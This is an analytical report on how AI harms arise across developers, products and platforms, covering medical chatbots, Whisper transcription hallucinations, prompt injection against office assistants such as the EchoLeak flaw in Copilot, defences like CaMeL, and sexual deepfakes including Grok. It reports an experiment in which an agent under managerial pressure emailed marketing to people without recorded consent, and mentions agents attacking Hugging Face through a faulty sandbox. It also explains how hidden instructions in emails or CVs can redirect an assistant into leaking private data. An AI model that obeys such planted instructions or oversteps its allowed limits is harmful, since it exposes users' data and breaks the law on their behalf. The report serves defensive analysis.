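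The study's participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and a frightened person might behave differently. The models date from 2024, and newer ones probably have more medical knowledge, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether that would help real users. Poor communication also explains only part of the failures, because the models chose the wrong course of action nearly half the time even when they were given all the facts.

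### Text that nobody spoke

The best-documented fault in medical transcription comes from the model itself. OpenAI released the speech-recognition model Whisper in 2022. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through it in the spring of 2023. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

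About 1.4% of the transcripts contained text that nobody had spoken. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added a sentence about combining softened butter in a large mixing bowl. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of these hallucinations harmful because they described violence, made up names, relationships or illnesses, or imitated an authority such as a newscaster. Hallucinations appeared in 1.7% of transcripts for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Long pauses seem to contribute, because hallucinations were more common in recordings with a larger share of silence or background noise.

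Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings on which Whisper had hallucinated through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and found no comparable hallucinations. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison favoured the rivals, however, because it used only recordings on which Whisper had already failed, and so could not detect hallucinations that occurred only in the other services. By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced hallucinations.

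The 1.4% figure is therefore historical, but Whisper still invents text. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested several versions of Whisper on audio that contained no speech. The large-v3 version wrote words for 62% of 42 clips of background room noise and for 90% of 1,168 clips of other non-speech sounds. Koenecke and colleagues found a far lower rate because they used recordings of people talking. Whisper transcribes speech very well and fails mostly when there is none. Consultations have many moments without speech, for example while the doctor examines the patient or types.

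According to Zolkepli, the part of Whisper that writes the transcript is a language model guided by the sound. When the sound provides little evidence, the model relies on what it learned about likely text and produces a fluent sentence.

The fault may also spread to other models. Developers often train new speech models on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out the hallucinations. Zolkepli argues that the filtered data contains almost no silent clips with a blank transcript, so the new model never learns to leave silence blank. This is plausible, but his main comparison covers three OpenAI versions of Whisper and two Malay adaptations, so it doesn't measure how badly the fault affects models trained on Whisper's transcripts.

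OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts" where errors could have serious consequences. Fortune (2024) reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had nevertheless started using a Whisper-based tool from the medical software company Nabla. In one transcript that Fortune described, Whisper invented a medication called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

### Errors in the finished notes

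An AI scribe usually turns speech into text and then uses a language model to write a structured medical note, so errors can enter at either stage. Recent evaluations have mostly examined the finished note, which is what the next doctor will read, and they rarely identify which stage caused an error.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, sent every bidder the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals reviewed the resulting notes. All 20 approved suppliers' systems made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine invented material, including the statement "no masses found" when nobody had mentioned masses. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental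 health in at least one of the two tests.

Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate per consultation. The results may overstate the products' accuracy, because suppliers produced the notes without supervision and could have run the recordings several times. But the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, cautions that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025 and that these products change quickly.

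Stephen Crawford, the responsible minister, replied that the errors had occurred during testing and not in appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The tests don't show that any patient was harmed, but the suppliers won approval despite the errors. Accuracy counted for 4% of a bidder's score and having a presence in Ontario counted for 30%, and a bidder could have scored zero for accuracy and still qualified.

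In a study published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026, researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration compared notes that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote from recordings of standardised patient visits, according to RT Magazine's *AI Scribe Tools Inferior to Human Clinician Notes*. The study used five cases, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, according to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the scribes' notes were consistently worse, especially in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. Clinicians may write better notes in a study than at the end of a long day, so the gap could be smaller in ordinary practice.

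### How the product changes the danger

Suppose an AI scribe writes "no masses found" after an examination in which the doctor said nothing about masses. How dangerous this error is depends on whether people can check the note. If the product keeps the recording and links each sentence of the note to the moment it came from, the doctor can check the sentence in seconds. If it deletes the recording, the doctor has only her memory, and a colleague who reads the note a year later has nothing to check it against.

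Keeping recordings also creates a risk. In September 2024, an unapproved transcription tool at an Ontario hospital recorded staff discussing patients at a meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former employees. That harm came entirely from the application, as did the problem with the council chatbot's storage setting. Keeping the audio only until the doctor approves the note might be a reasonable compromise, though it would not help the colleague a year later.

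An application developer might add a second model to check the note against the transcript. But a sentence the speech model invented would be in the transcript too, so the check would miss it. To avoid this common-cause failure, the checker needs the recording and a speech model without the same fault.

Most scribes depend on the clinician to check the note. The Veterans Health Administration researchers recommend using scribes only for drafts that a clinician reviews and edits. Official guidelines in Ontario told doctors to review the notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. The Auditor General recommended requiring confirmation, although a doctor can click a box without reading carefully. An expert quoted in The Hospitalist considers omissions by far the most common error and warns that they are harder to notice than invented details, because the rest of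 the note still reads coherently.

OpenAI's own Whisper software has settings that help suppress text when nobody is speaking, but Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a popular program for running AI models, has none of them. An application developer who switches to vLLM could therefore make the inherited fault worse without changing the model. The developer can reduce the fault by using a separate speech detector to remove silent stretches before Whisper processes them.

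### Is safety a property of a model?

In the 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that whether an output is harmful depends on its use, and that the model often lacks the information to tell. Their main example is a phishing email, which tries to trick people into giving away passwords or installing malicious software. Its text may look exactly like ordinary business correspondence, because the dangerous part is the link or attachment. A model that refused to write anything resembling a phishing email would refuse a lot of legitimate work. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, and that asking whether a model is safe makes little sense without specifying a setting.

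Many researchers accept at least that safety depends on context, and *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a University of Pennsylvania workshop, records a consensus on this point. An invented "thank you for watching" is a nuisance in video subtitles, but an invented drug in a medical record could injure someone. Bean and colleagues' results also support the argument, since the same models did well on exam questions but failed to help the public.

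Critics can reply that some capabilities are dangerous in almost any setting, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though no product or customer was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the faulty sandbox was part of the setting. That is true, but it weakens their practical conclusion. If only a few heavily protected settings make a capability safe, the developer has good reason to control the model itself before learning how each customer will use it.

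The critics also reply that fixes made in an application leave the fault in the model. A developer can remove silence or block phrases that Whisper often invents, but every other product built on the same model needs these measures too. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that adjusting the internal signals the model computes from audio reduced hallucinations on non-speech audio from 87% to 27% for Whisper large-v3, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

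Such repairs can create new faults. One Malay adaptation in Zolkepli's tests was trained on non-speech audio and wrote words for only 17% of the room-noise clips. But it recovered only 41% of phrases actually spoken by people or synthetic voices, compared with 70% for the original large-v3. In a medical record, that would mean fewer inventions and more omissions. Zolkepli's remedy is to train the model on both non-speech audio and recordings that contain the phrases it tends to invent. His best version wrote words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 83% of spoken phrases, though it still wrote words for 48% of a harder set of real recordings without speech.

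Neither of these repairs came from OpenAI. Whisper's weights are public, so anyone with the skill can modify them, and a company that makes a medical scribe could install a repaired version itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about how to judge harm is persuasive, but it doesn't establish who should fix a fault. The harm from an invented sentence depends on the setting, but it may still be easiest to prevent such sentences by changing the model.

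### What each organisation can see and change

| | Advice to the public | Transcription |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Sees conversations in its own app; can test with real users and train the model to ask for missing symptoms | Can test the model on silence and noise, and retrain it |
| Product maker | Sees how people use its chatbot; can add fixed questions and clearer warnings | Sees doctors' corrections if it collects them; can remove silence, keep audio and require approval of notes |
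| Hospital | Often sees only the patients who turn up; can ask what a chatbot advised | Sees errors in its own records; can test products before buying, train staff and audit notes |
| Medical-device regulator | Can require evidence if the chatbot counts as a medical device | Can require evidence if the scribe counts as a medical device |

Model developers may know less about other companies' products than the table suggests. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that many safeguards in a developer's own app may be missing when other companies connect to the model directly. They found little published research on how widely or how well these companies add their own safeguards. Only 4% of the AI companies' safety and reliability papers they examined dealt with high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion.

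A regulator's powers depend largely on whether the product is legally a medical device. In 2016, the US Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). To qualify, the software must support a clinician's decision without driving it and let the clinician understand the reasons for a recommendation. Tools that give such advice to patients generally count as devices, according to the training provider CITI Program.

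That seems to cover medical chatbots, but the guidance doesn't make their status clear. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA announced no new or clarified policy for health chatbots or symptom checkers. Another law firm, Frier Levitt, adds that the guidance doesn't directly address tools that help clinicians write notes. General-purpose chatbots are especially hard to classify, because whether a product counts as a device depends heavily on what its maker intends it for. A company that advertises a symptom checker may have to meet requirements that don't apply to a general chatbot answering the same question.

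In April 2025 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, told hospitals and clinicians to use only AI scribes registered as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class. The Auditor General of Ontario cited this as an example of stronger regulation. Few products seem to have met the standard. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* identified 118 scribe products on the UK market in November 2025, and only nine of them explicitly claimed Class I status.

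On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) narrowed the definition of a medical device. According to the consultant York (2026), it excludes tools that only transcribe, summarise or draft notes, if a clinician reviews the output. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* confirms that products intended to support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions are still devices. The new rule is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view because it classifies a product by its purpose and whether a clinician reviews its output, regardless of the model it uses.

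Its weakness is that it relies heavily on that check, and a clinician who is likely to notice an absurd drug name may well miss a symptom left out of the note. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology enabled products* does not cover scribes that are not medical devices, and advises healthcare users to consider what information and practices they need to use them safely. NHS England keeps a registry of suppliers, but suppliers certify themselves, according to the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service. Hospitals therefore have to do much of the checking, often without knowing which speech model a product contains.

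A hospital could run its own test with recorded consultations that include long silences, similar-sounding drug names and a patient who mentions something important in passing. Hospitals could share these recordings and use them to test any supplier or model. Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026) reports that the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates safety problems across England's health service, has launched an investigation. An investigator who can compare notes from many hospitals might recognise a shared fault that each hospital had taken for an isolated mistake, but would need some of the original recordings to trace it to a speech model.

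## Office assistants that follow instructions hidden in documents

Whisper invents sentences without anyone wanting it to. Products can also inherit a fault that outsiders exploit on purpose. Many companies now connect language models to their email, calendars and shared files, so that an employee can ask for a summary of a dispute with a supplier and get one that draws on all of them. To write it, the model has to read text from strangers, and a stranger can write instructions. In *prompt injection*, someone puts instructions into text that a model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. (Specialists call this the indirect kind, because users can also try to manipulate a model directly.)

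### Why models confuse text with instructions

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, one of its technical directors. It gives the example of a recruiter who tells a model to score job applicants' CVs. If an applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model may do so. The model has no separate channel for instructions, so it receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one stream of text and predicts what should come next.

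SQL injection is an older attack on websites, in which a visitor types a database command into an ordinary form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent it completely by sending their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. But the attacks went on for more than a decade before better defaults made them rare. Programmers can't separate instructions from other text this way in a language model, and David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully remove the weakness.

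He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable". He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to distrust any product that claims to stop them. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. His argument is based on how current models work, and might not apply to a different kind of model.

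### The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. In January 2025 the start-up Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot leak a company's internal data by emailing an employee, even if the employee didn't click on anything. Aim's researchers found the flaw, which they named EchoLeak, after about three months of working out how Copilot operates, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025).

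The flaw put at risk any data that Copilot could look up for that employee. United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists emails, Teams conversations, and documents stored in OneDrive and SharePoint. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Nobody is known to have used the flaw to steal data, and Microsoft said its customers were unaffected. Microsoft was in the best position to know because it runs the service, but it also had an interest in reporting no harm.

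Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own product. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft applied the fix on its servers, so customers had nothing to install. The repair took five months. Microsoft tried a first fix in April, then found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that this was a very long time for such a repair, and that it took so long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and teach them about a new kind of flaw.

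Customers could have limited which files Copilot reached, but they could hardly have discovered EchoLeak themselves. The official record, GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), describes the flaw in one sentence, which gives companies with similar products almost nothing to check. Aim published its research after Microsoft had fixed the flaw, hoping that other suppliers would look for the same problem.

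In June 2026 Microsoft published a record of another Copilot flaw, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), which has the same title as the EchoLeak record and nearly the same description. The two flaws may have worked quite differently, but a second flaw is unsurprising if the first repair blocked particular routes of attack and left the model as easy to confuse as before.

### Three conditions for a leak

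*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) attributes the leak to a "lethal trifecta" of exposure to untrusted text, access to private data and a way to send data out. Untrusted text is dangerous because of a weakness in the model. The application developer, sometimes together with the customer, decides whether the assistant can access private data and send data out.

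Suppose an accountancy firm has an email assistant that reads the partners' incoming mail, searches client files and sends replies. A stranger sends an email with a hidden instruction to send back a client's tax return. If the model follows the instruction, the assistant emails the tax return to the stranger.

The firm could let the assistant read only messages that colleagues wrote. This would keep the stranger's email from the model, but the partners would lose help with most of their mail. The instruction would still reach the model if a colleague forwarded the email.

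Alternatively, the assistant could read all the mail but have no access to client files. It might still follow the stranger's instructions, but it would have no tax return to send. It could answer questions about fees and opening hours, but couldn't tell a client whether her return had been filed. The mailbox also contains a lot of private data, so the developer would have to show the model one message at a time.

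The firm could also let the assistant read everything but only write drafts, which a partner checks and sends. The hidden instruction could then spoil a draft, but the tax return would stay in the firm unless the partner sent it without checking the draft. The developer would have to block every other way for the assistant to contact the outside world, including opening web pages. For many offices, this would probably add the least work of the three restrictions, because somebody should be reading the replies anyway.

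These restrictions work without any improvement in the model, but they only address data theft. An assistant that can delete files or pay invoices could still do damage on a stranger's instructions without sending any data out.

David C recommends a more general rule, which came from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger can't open the accountancy firm's files or pay its bills, so an assistant that is reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. The rule would protect the firm whichever model it used, and it covers damage as well as theft. But it rules out much of what makes an assistant useful, such as answering a client's question by looking in the client's file.

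### Training models to resist

Model developers can reduce the weakness with further training that teaches a model to give instructions in a retrieved document less authority than its user's. Application developers can add filters that remove suspicious instructions, mark the untrusted text, or repeat the user's request after it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, point out that these methods generally rely on behaviour the model has learned, so they give no firm guarantee.

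Tests on five models from different families used simulated tasks with attacks planted in the data. Against agents without a structural defence, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker who sent five emails would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because a model that resists one message will probably resist a similar one. But a real attacker can study what failed and change the next message, while a benchmark's attacks are usually fixed in advance.

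Training is still worthwhile because it benefits every product built on the model, but an office assistant that reads thousands of messages from strangers also needs other safeguards.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, assumes that attackers will sometimes fool a model and limits what the fooled model can do. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing the work between two models.

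Suppose a partner at the accountancy firm asks the assistant to email the bookkeeper the total of a supplier's latest invoice. A planning model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the total and email it to the bookkeeper. A second model reads the invoice and extracts the total, but it has no tools, so it can't search for or send anything. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks which values came from untrusted text and checks each action against security policies. An instruction hidden in the invoice might make the second model report the wrong total, but it can't add a step or change the recipient, because the planning model never reads the invoice.

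Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. In a rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded. This protection depends on the policies as well as the separation. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness fell sharply.

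Separating instructions from data cannot help much when the user asks the agent to treat the data as instructions. In one test, for example, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The same problem arises when an accountant tells her assistant to pay a bill as the supplier's letter directs.

CaMeL's protection can also disappear when several agents work together, even if each agent has it individually. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that one agent can pass untrusted text to another as part of a request, and the second agent then treats it as trusted. Their remedy sends requests and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, which reduced the attack rate to 0.0%.

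Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable. But in the *SecureClaw* tests, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. In the *Secure-CUA* (2026) tests of agents that operate websites, undefended agents completed 55.12% of the tasks, a version of CaMeL completed 13.17%, and the paper's own design completed 53.55%.

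Both unfavourable comparisons come from researchers promoting a rival design, and both used adapted versions of CaMeL. But a large loss on websites is plausible, because a planner that can't look at a page has to prepare for everything the page might contain, which is much harder than planning to forward an invoice total. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from their multi-agent version tended to shrink as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest.

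CaMeL is also more expensive to run. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the models generated about 456,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on 17 computer tasks with CaMeL, up from about 13,000 without it. Part of the increase may be because the defended agents had five attempts at each task. A firm might reasonably accept these drawbacks for payments and client files, and use a simpler assistant for arranging meetings.

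### An experiment on a small firm's instructions

Someone has to decide what an agent may do, and a small firm may have nobody with the time or expertise. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulated such a firm, a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff and a compliance consultant who works two days a month. An AI agent had to email quarterly performance updates to clients. Only current clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing were eligible, which in the main comparison meant 14 of the 415 people in the firm's invented records.

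Voroshilov gave the agent one of two sets of instructions. One described the task and its three limits, and the other said only that the agent helped with client communications and quarterly reporting. A simulated manager then sent up to six increasingly impatient messages asking for more recipients, but never permitted the agent to ignore a limit. The experiment tests pressure from a legitimate user rather than prompt injection, since it included no hidden instructions from strangers.

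Each row of the table covers 15 runs under the six-message pressure.

| Instructions | Added controls | Runs with a search beyond eligible clients | Runs with emails to ineligible people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits stated | None | 15 | 4 |
| Vague | None | 15 | 13 |
| Vague | Log and a check before sending | 15 | 0 |
| Vague | Limits restated at every turn, log and a check before sending | 11 | 0 |
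| Vague | All of these, plus restricted search | 0 | 0 |

The paper's abstract compares 13 runs with two, but the two came from a milder version in which the manager sent only three messages. The like-for-like comparison is 13 against four, which is still a large difference. In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people, 131 of whom (60%) had no demonstrable consent on record. Voroshilov puts the share without consent at 94%, but that is roughly the share who were ineligible for any reason.

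The check before sending seems the most useful result for a small firm. With only that check and a log, the agent tried to email ineligible people between two and 12 times per run, and the software blocked every attempt. The check did not depend on the model's judgement, so it should also stop an agent misled by a stranger from emailing the wrong people. The drawback was that in two of the 15 runs the agent reached no clients at all.

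The paper's subtitle claims that deployment practice, "not model capability", determines whether agents comply. The experiment doesn't establish this, because nearly all the runs used one model, deepseek-chat. Voroshilov also ran GPT-4o twice with the vague instructions, but both runs hit a length limit before finishing. To compare the effects of deployment practice and model capability, he would have needed to run several models with both sets of instructions. A more capable model might have refused even with the vague ones.

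The results do support the narrower claim that the same model can obey or break the law depending on a sentence in its instructions. The firm's records also affected which requirement the agent relaxed. When very few clients had recorded their consent, the agent dropped the consent requirement in all 15 runs, but with different records it kept that requirement and relaxed the one about professional investors. A model developer could not have tested for this without seeing the customer's database. However, the evidence comes from one invented firm and one task, and Voroshilov designed the controls, scored the runs alone and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance.

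*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, which Microsoft helped to fund, would keep a firm that uses an agent primarily responsible to its regulator. It also distinguishes choosing the goal, which the user still does, from choosing the means, which the user leaves to the agent. Voroshilov's manager wanted more recipients and left the means to the agent. Someone at the firm should have stated the limits, but the agent's supplier could also have made the agent refuse to send marketing to anyone without recorded consent.

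### What the makers of agents disclose

A firm that wants to choose a safer agent will find little information to guide it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents, using public information up to 31 December 2025. Nearly all the agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so a new way around one family's training could affect many products at once. This is a particular worry when competing banks use the same models. The concentration also helps evaluators, who need to examine only a few models, but testing those models won't show what each product allows them to do.

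The makers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Of 240 entries on safety, 135 were blank. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card (a safety report published by the developer) that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues found documented defences against prompt injection for seven agents.

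A company with a blank entry may still have tested its product. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and only four companies gave substantive comments on their entries. Some companies may have good reasons to keep the details of their defences private, but customers can't take undisclosed tests into account when choosing a product.

Some suppliers also leave protection to the customer. Of the 13 agents for business workflows, seven had safeguards that the customer could set up but no documented sandbox or other containment. A large bank has security staff who can set up these safeguards, but Voroshilov's asset manager does not. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* finds that no single organisation bears clear responsibility for agents built on other companies' models. The EU AI Act divides its duties between models and applications.

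The agent's supplier can still make a large difference through its default settings, since many small firms will never change them. HubSpot, which sells customer relationship software, requires approval for its Breeze agents' actions by default, although agents that start automatically can run without it. A supplier could go further and switch off file access and sending before selling an agent that reads outside mail. The customer would have to turn each one on, and the supplier could explain the danger before allowing both at once.

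## Sexual deepfakes, from training data to platform

A sexual deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, video or recording that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act without that person's consent. The user of the AI product is usually the one doing the harm, and the victim may never have used the product. Making and spreading a deepfake can involve a dataset, an image model, a modified version of that model, a site that hosts the modified model, an app, a payment company and a social network. The organisations behind each of these can make the abuse harder, but people who want such images tend to move to whichever supplier still allows them.

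### Training data

Image models learn from pictures paired with captions. In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, a list of links to almost six billion such pairs on the public web. Early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion learned from parts of it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material. His methods included comparing the dataset with digital fingerprints of known illegal images. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of the entries.

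LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, published a cleaned version after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations. Earlier that year, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Stability AI and other developers had pledged to check their training data for such material, under voluntary principles from the child-safety organisation Thorn. Fingerprint checks are fairly cheap, and LAION could probably have arranged one before it published the original dataset.

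Cleaning the list did not change models already trained on it. Removing illegal images also leaves much of the problem in place. About one in 1.8 million entries was suspect, and Thiel did not attribute the models' abilities to those entries alone, because a model can combine subjects that it learned separately. Developers therefore also have to consider legal pornography. Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. The new model was worse at depicting naked people, as intended, but many users complained and some kept the earlier version.

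### Models that nobody can recall

Users could keep the model because its weights were already on their own computers. A developer that openly releases a model's weights can't block abusive requests or close abusers' accounts.

*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, concludes that open models need safeguards from several organisations. The report, which came out of a workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI held with GitHub in April 2024, uses intimate images as an example. Model developers can source training data responsibly and screen it. Both they and those who modify the models can add filters to prevent the generation of such images. Hosting sites can enforce rules against models tailored to make them. Application developers can detect abuse and give people a way to report it, and social networks can limit the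 spread of images that the other safeguards miss.

Srikumar and colleagues also point out that some hosts let visitors run a model directly on the site. These hosts can monitor use much as an application developer can, so it seems fair to expect the same of them. A host that only offers files for download can't see how people use them afterwards, but it can check how the files are labelled.

The division of duties is sensible, but it is an initial consensus among workshop participants, and nobody has to follow it. GitHub is itself a host. The report also acknowledges that safeguards may not survive modification and that licences forbidding abuse are hard to enforce.

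In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell counted nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of image models that imitated particular people, mostly on the hosting site Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% targeted women. Many were labelled in ways that indicated a sexual purpose, but the download count doesn't measure abuse, because some users may have wanted an innocent portrait of a film star.

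In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, after years of complaints had failed to bring about a ban. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 of the banned models, which users had copied there. The title of *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study that maps the technologies behind these images, fits this problem. A shared list of removed models would help hosts more than separate bans, because a host can easily recognise a copied file that another host has already reported.

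*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that safeguards in the original model are worthwhile even though a determined user can train them away. It finds that a small number of openly released video models have become the dominant tools for making realistic sexual deepfake videos. It concludes that developers who release capable models without cleaning the data or adding safeguards foreseeably contribute to harm they could have reduced, and that hosts who don't moderate do the same. Users may have settled on these few models for reasons other than missing safeguards, such as quality or hardware requirements. Still, the argument only requires that safeguards deter some of the people who would otherwise have made a video. They probably do, since many abusers use apps because they have no technical skill.

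### Nudify apps and the businesses around them

A "nudify" app turns a user's photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Many measures that suit other products are useless here. The developer of the council's chatbot would have welcomed a warning about outdated housing law, but the operator of a nudify app already knows that it makes fake nudes and sells it for that purpose.

The operator still depends on app stores to distribute the app, search engines and social networks to bring in customers, and payment companies to collect the money. Any of these businesses can refuse to serve the operator without knowing which model the app uses. But the operator can return under another name, or run a website, which doesn't need an app store's approval.

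Lawsuits have had some success. The San Francisco city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024, and by June 2025 ten of the sites were offline or no longer accessible in California. A site that blocks California can still serve users elsewhere.

Social networks come last in the chain, after someone has made the image. They can compare uploads with fingerprints of images that victims have reported, which stops copies from spreading without anyone having to view them again. But a newly generated image won't match any of these fingerprints, and the victim has to discover it before reporting it. In September, Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

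### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which bought the social network X in March 2025. xAI later became part of SpaceX and is now called SpaceXAI. In late 2025, X added Grok's image editor to its service. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a stranger could then take an ordinary photo from someone else's post, turn it into a sexualised image and circulate it on X. Users could also ask Grok in a public post to alter a picture, and Grok would publish the result from its own account. Around the end of December, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women and children.

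The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images Grok produced in the 11 days from 29 December. From this sample, it estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images, of which roughly 23,000 appeared to show children.

People have since repeated these numbers less carefully. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the second figure as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The group extrapolated this figure from a sample, so it isn't a minimum, and counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so some of the images may have been legal. The group also didn't examine the users' requests, and couldn't tell how many images showed real people who had not consented. *Sexual Deepfakes* (Entrevue, 2026)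 therefore goes beyond the evidence when it claims that Grok contributed to millions of non-consensual explicit images. But even if only one in a hundred of the three million fitted that description, Grok would have produced 30,000 in less than a fortnight.

On 14 January 2026 X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing in places where that is illegal. X also limited image creation and editing to paying accounts, saying this would improve accountability, according to The Independent's *Mother of Elon Musk's child sues his AI company*. A restriction that depends on local law gives a woman in one country little protection from a user in another. Requiring payment makes users easier to identify but doesn't change what images the tool will produce. Virginia alleges that people went on producing abusive images after the change.

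Reuters later found that Grok still generated sexualised images of people even when the user said the people shown had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Refusing such a request requires no subtle judgement, because the user has already said there was no consent.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Ofcom opened an investigation into X the same month, as did the European Commission under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. California's attorney general also began an investigation. These regulators acted quickly, but the British and European inquiries have been slow. As of October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but was still deciding whether X had broken its duties on illegal content. If it has reasonable grounds to think so, it must issue a provisional view and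 let X respond before making a final decision. The Commission's investigation was also still open in early December.

American states have acted through their own laws. Minnesota banned nudify apps and websites from 1 August 2026, with fines of $500,000 per violation, and xAI failed to block the law, as TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports. On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the former xAI companies under consumer protection laws, alleging that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also alleges that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. That claim could succeed even against a company that had made no promises about its safeguards.

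### When one company owns the model, the application and the platform

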